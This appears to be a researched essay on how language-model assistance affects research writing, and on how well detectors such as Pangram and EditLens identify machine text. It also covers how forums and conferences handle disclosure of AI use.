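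Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation based on logs from 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and interviews with 19 people as their sessions were replayed. Writers often hadn't worked out what they thought before a suggestion appeared. They then decided whether they agreed with it instead of coming up with ideas, and elaborated on what it had raised. Topics mentioned in a suggestion were more likely to appear in the essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

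The EA Forum author describes something similar happening in a group. At a meeting to write an AI safety grant proposal, the lead author presented ten ideas from ChatGPT and cancelled the planned brainstorming. People who suggested alternatives were told that the ideas were already settled. The EA Forum author considered ChatGPT's ideas clichéd and six years out of date, and says other teams had already carried them out, but the project was funded. A stubborn lead author could have done the same with ten ideas of their own, but a chatbot makes it easy to arrive with ten ideas before anyone else has started thinking.

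The experiments on opinions have limits too. The teams made the assistants one-sided on purpose, they surveyed people shortly after the writing task, and the three studies share several researchers. An ordinary chatbot drafting a paper on hints isn't told to take a side, but if it keeps writing that the quiz chatbot "concealed" the hint, the researcher may start to think of the missing mentions as concealment. None of these studies tests whether a model's ordinary word choices can influence an expert this way.

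### Thinking before, after and instead of writing

Authors who draft with models reply that they do the thinking beforehand, while dictating or outlining. The school experiments give this some support, since the pupils seem to have gained most from tasks that made them reflect and analyse, and an author can do both while talking. Feng and colleagues regard model-assisted writing as language support that leaves the research questions, study design and responsibility with people, though they acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice. How much thinking an author misses probably depends on how complete her outline is. If she writes only "Maths 50%, history 30%", the model has to explain the difference, unless she adds her own explanation, such as "probably because of where the hint came".

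Some evidence also supports starting without a model. In the fourth session of the brain-recording study, the people who had previously written unaided used a model for the first time. They remembered their work well, and their essays mostly scored above average. This evidence is weak because the groups were very small and the topics were familiar. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three opinion studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

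A model can also make an author think more by criticizing her draft. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest experiment with researchers, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They took 31,020 arXiv preprints and, for about half, emailed the authors a link to a model's feedback on their paper. Over the next month, those papers were revised 12.55% more often than the rest. That is only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, though many authors may never have opened the link. The increase was clearest among authors early in their careers and those outside English-speaking countries, with no clear effect among more senior authors. The extra revisions seemed to concern substance more than grammar, but the study didn't test whether they improved the papers.

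The last reply is that authors can spend the time they save on experiments. The researcher would learn more from an afternoon rerunning the quiz with every hint in the same place than from one polishing her explanation of the difference. But using a model doesn't always save time. The programmers with an assistant weren't significantly faster. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of 24 students, found that those with unlimited access to a model spent longer on their essays than the other groups, without writing measurably better ones. Authors may also use any time they save to write more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people posted many more preprints after adopting models, which suggests they didn't spend all the extra time checking each result.

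### From students to experienced researchers

Researchers might learn more or less from writing than the pupils in the school experiments did. A researcher can't look up her mistakes about a new result the way a pupil can look up mistakes about photosynthesis, so she may depend more on noticing problems herself. But she has also been thinking about the result for months before writing. The experiments therefore make it plausible that researchers learn something from writing, but don't show how much.

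Experience probably protects people from losing a skill they have practised for years, but it may help less with new material. Over half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and the unassisted group still scored higher at every level of experience. Alignment researchers have to learn new methods all the time, and PhD students are also learning to write papers. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, found that neither academic seniority nor experience with AI automatically led to more responsible use.

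A model may have less influence on an author's opinions when she already has firm views and good evidence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without strong attitudes may infer what they believe from what they have just written. If so, a model is unlikely to change the researcher's mind about whether the count was 200, but it could well influence what she thinks the count means.

No known experiment has randomly assigned researchers or graduate students to write up their own work with or without a model and then tested their understanding. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skill formation across society. Fan proposes linking people's usage records to independent tests and varying whether the AI provides answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

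A useful version of this study for alignment research would recruit authors who each have two finished results to write up. Each author would draft one paper herself and have a model draft the other from her notes, with a coin toss deciding which. Both papers would get the same total hours, so she could spend any time the model saved on further experiments. Afterwards, she would answer an expert's questions about each paper without a model, and reviewers who didn't know which paper the model had drafted would count the errors. She would also state her interpretation of each result before and after the paper is written, and the team would check whether it had moved towards the interpretation the model gives when asked separately.

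With two papers per author, the number of authors needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2(1-\rho)}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between an author's two scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the effect is as large as the average in the school experiments (0.30), the study needs about 87 authors. If it is only 0.21, as in the true experiments, it needs about 178. Adding a condition in which authors dictate first, or get only criticism from the model, would test the replies as well.

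Testing for a decline in skill would take longer. Researchers would have to stick to one way of writing for perhaps a year and take writing tests without a model at the start and end. Keeping the comparison group away from models could be the hardest part. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next one despite explicit warnings.

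## Whether machine text can be detected and disclosure enforced

A forum or conference can't watch its authors write, so its labels and bans affect only machine text that a detector or reader recognizes, or that the author admits to. The best detectors now rarely flag text written entirely by a person, but the share of machine text they catch varies widely.

### How a detector classifies a text

To train a detector, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had language models rewrite some of the abstracts that the journal PNAS published before ChatGPT. They then trained a small language model to tell 3,164 originals from their rewrites. The detector scores new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of about 31,000 other human-written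 abstracts, a false positive rate of 1%. Raising the threshold would reduce false accusations but cause the detector to miss more machine text.

Other detectors don't need this training. They measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Binoculars, a free detector of this kind, was one of four public detectors that each missed over two-thirds of the rewrites.

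A detector that can only answer "human" or "machine" is little help with a draft that a person wrote and a model edited. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained one to estimate how much a model changed. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Pangram Labs, whose detector the EA Forum and NeurIPS use. They took human texts, had models edit them with 303 different instructions, and calculated how far each edit departed from the original. One of their two measures compares short phrases:

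$$\text{change} = 1 - \frac{\text{phrases in the edit with a close match in the original}}{\text{all phrases in the edit}}.$$

If a model edits a paragraph by the researcher with the quiz experiment, and 30 of the 40 phrases in the new version closely match hers, the change is 0.25, because 10 of the 40 phrases don't. EditLens learns to predict this number from the edited text alone, because a moderator doesn't have the original. For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as machine-generated, and in between as edited.

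This measure ignores deletions. If the model only cuts her caveat that the chatbot may not have needed the hint, the measured change is zero, although the paragraph now claims more than she meant.

A single score also can't distinguish a light polish of a whole post from a complete rewrite of one section. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then gives separate numbers for how much of the text a model edited and how heavily it edited those parts. Its overall scores closely track those of EditLens. A forum could use both numbers to give more informative labels than "Partly AI-written".

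The vendor of EditLens reports that the detector was 94% accurate at telling human text from text with any AI involvement, and 90% accurate at sorting texts into human, edited and generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller public version in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. It caught 90% of fully machine-written English texts, but only 73% when they left out texts from the collection it was trained on. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 8% of a sample of web pages from before 2022, apparently because of the sites' templates. An error rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another.

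### Independent tests of Pangram and its rivals

Pangram, the commercial detector, wrongly flags human text far less often. The company claims a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000 on academic essays, and independent tests have come fairly close to that. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and on machine versions of them. They chose the thresholds that worked best on those same texts, which overstates every detector's accuracy. Epoch AI used the detectors' default settings on blog posts, fiction and scientific prose. Some of its machine text came from a plain request, and some came from models asked to imitate an author's style after seeing five passages.

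| Test of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday genres, models from 2025 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2% |
| Plain request (Epoch AI) | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Imitation of an author, all genres (Epoch AI) | The same 495 | 10% |
| Imitation of an author, scientific prose only (Epoch AI) | 0 of 165 | 25% |
| Scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on model |
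| Web pages from before 2022 (Visokay and colleagues) | 2 of 20,100 | – |

GPTZero did about as well as Pangram in Epoch AI's test, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, mostly fiction. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that a few other detectors flagged every human text they were given. Vendors are a poor source on their competitors. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives Originality.ai a false positive rate of 9.24%, but Jabarian and Imas found at most 2.2% a year later, on different texts.

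The very low error rates apply when detectors label a text as written by a model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT and found few false positives for the label "AI", but many more when "mixed" was also counted as a positive. The EA Forum is therefore probably more likely to mislabel a fully human-written post "Partly AI-written" than "~Entirely AI Written".

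Detectors have a bad reputation among second-language writers, mainly because of a 2023 finding, reported in Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, that they classified more than half of essays by non-native English students as machine-written. Those detectors are obsolete, and newer tests don't suggest error rates near that high. But none of the tests in the table gives a separate figure for second-language writers, and PNAS abstracts have been through an editorial process that a forum post hasn't. A more common problem now may be that a detector correctly identifies a model's wording in text from someone who only wanted help with their English. Having a model translate doesn't reliably avoid this. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, so someone who follows Grunewald's advice to write in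 their first language can't know what label the translation will get.

Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, though Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained largely accurate. A detector's result on a 40-word forum comment is still weak grounds for an accusation.

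### Why so much machine text gets through

Epoch AI's imitation test resembles how Neel Nanda works, giving Gemini samples of his past writing. Such samples would also help someone hide that a model had written everything. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated scientific prose, Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. If they are not counted, Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations falls from 10% to 6%.

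Nakajima and Mizuno had a model reduce each abstract to its key points, then expand those points into a new abstract, which resembles drafting from an outline. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. It also missed a larger share in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%). Pangram has since retired the version they tested, and they didn't include Claude, which many LessWrong authors use, so these figures can't be applied directly to today's forum posts.

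Their own detectors show why the results vary. When they trained a detector only on a company's earlier models, it caught at least 85% of rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 later versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. A detector can thus work well for a year and then suddenly fail on a new model. Huang and colleagues' detector had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

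Adding a new detector for each model doesn't solve the problem, because their mistakes add up. If 23 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, independently of one another, the share that at least one of them flagged would be

$$1 - 0.99^{23} \approx 21\%.$$

The detectors' mistakes partly overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%, or about one honest author in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false positives below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

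### How many flags are wrong

The share of flagged posts that are human-written depends on how many submissions are machine-written, not only on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It correctly flags 180 posts and wrongly flags 8 of the 800 human ones, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 submissions are machine-written, the same detector makes 18 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

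| Machine-written, out of 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 18 | 0.2 | 1% |

The last row uses the rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, 1 in 5,000. At that rate, false accusations nearly disappear even if machine text is rare. But a forum that lowers its threshold to catch more machine text, as LessWrong announced it would, will also make more false accusations. A flag is more likely to be wrong in groups that seldom submit machine text. If LessWrong's established users submit it less often than its new users do, a larger share of the flags on their posts will be mistaken, even with the same detector.

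A reader who takes an unflagged post for human writing will sometimes be wrong. In the first row, 20 of the 812 unflagged posts, or 2.5%, are machine-written. If the detector caught only one machine-written post in five, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, the share would be about 17%.

### What people can recognize

Justis Mills thinks that attentive readers will recognize machine prose. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The study hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles, half taken from magazines and newspapers and half written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the machine articles in the first batch but also labelled about half of the human ones as machine-written. This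 is no better than guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% of the machine articles in the same batch and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as machine-written. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. The group still recognized machine articles when the text was paraphrased or the model was told to disguise its style. The automatic detector GPTZero caught fewer than half of the disguised articles by o1-pro, which were the hardest batch.

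The group did much better than some of its members. One of the five caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, because they took informality as a sign of a human author. Another mistook 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude batch for machine text. So a single skilled moderator isn't equivalent to the panel, which cost about $14 per article. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five experts because their backgrounds resembled that of one person who had done very well, so the results show what skilled readers can do but not how common they are.

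Expertise in machine learning doesn't seem to be enough to recognize machine text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning abstracts to 69 people who knew the field and had all used language models. These readers felt confident, but they couldn't reliably tell human abstracts from ones that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had written or edited. An abstract has a fixed form and only about 200 words, so a long forum post should be easier to judge. But Mills's readers may be overestimating their ability in the same way.

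### How many authors admit it

Where detection fails, enforcement depends on authors disclosing their own use of models. Most journals ask for this disclosure, but few authors provide it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing. They estimate that by early 2025 there was one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of model use. They searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they missed any disclosures in cover letters or elsewhere in the paper. Still, signs of model use grew just as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

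Disclosure is still rare but increasing. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that a search of the Web of Science database for papers with a visible disclosure returned 1,221 in August 2024 and 4,647 a year later.

Disclosure is far more common at machine learning conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures of AI use in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, and in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR's threat to reject papers over undisclosed use probably helped, though computer scientists may also be more comfortable admitting that they use AI.

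Disclosures can be uninformative even when the disclosure rate is high. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. In it, the authors took full responsibility and said that a model had only polished the language. Pangram classified the statement as machine-written.

Authors also mostly disclose the uses of models that readers care least about. In a survey for the same study, 109 computer scientists thought authors usually need to disclose that a model proposed hypotheses or generated synthetic data, but rarely need to disclose editing. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing is surely more common than generating synthetic data, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone hid anything.

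*AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics papers, found that only about one in eight papers flagged by a detector disclosed AI use, and that the detector flagged only about one in seven papers that disclosed it. Some authors who were flagged but hadn't disclosed AI use were presumably hiding it, or thought light editing didn't count. Many who disclosed it but weren't flagged may have used a model for code or data, which leaves no trace in the prose. A detector therefore can't check most of what ICLR's 2027 rules require authors to disclose.

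### The price of honesty

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure tends to lower readers' trust in them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosure lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, whether or not they already suspected AI use. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) had 261 people judge authors before and after learning how much a model had helped. Learning this generally made the authors seem less trustworthy and less competent, especially in personal messages.

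The penalty may be smaller for alignment posts. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, readers who knew more about AI minded its use less, and some appreciated it. Akpinar and colleagues' readers rated human abstracts that a model had edited above purely human ones, and fully machine-written abstracts lowest. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary of that study, readers speculated about the origins of an abstract without a disclosure, while a disclosure settled the question and increased trust. So a researcher might face no penalty for telling such readers that a model edited her draft, but probably would for telling them it wrote the whole post. Some LessWrong and EA Forum users say they skip labelled text, which also suggests that knowing a lot about AI doesn't always make readers tolerant.

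The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, though both kinds led people to check sources more often. With so few participants, the study may have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure on trust. If the pattern holds, authors who explain exactly what the model did will lose the most trust, even though that explanation is the most useful to readers.

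Suppose the researcher would lose $L$ readers by disclosing that a model wrote her post, and $C$ readers if people found out that she had hidden it. If the chance of being found out is $d$, hiding it costs her $dC$ on average, so honesty pays only if

$$C > \frac{L}{d}.$$

For disclosure to be in an author's interest, the penalty for being caught has to be only slightly larger than the penalty for disclosing if a detector catches 90% of machine text, but five times as large if it catches 20%. Many authors are honest without doing this calculation, but under a voluntary rule they bear a penalty that less honest authors avoid. That fits the EA Forum's experience with its first rules.

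With automatic labels, an author can't avoid the label by staying silent, because it appears whenever the detector recognizes the text. An author who dictated her post may as well say so, since readers will already have seen the label. The detector will also wrongly label a few human writers, who are then penalized for text they wrote themselves.

Suspicion can hurt authors even without labels. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which peer reviewers often misjudged whether a model had helped with a text and gave it less credit when they thought so. A reliable detector can therefore protect an author who wrote every word. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that honest disclosure can also protect authors, because if a detector overstates how much the model did, they can point to a statement they made before anyone accused them.
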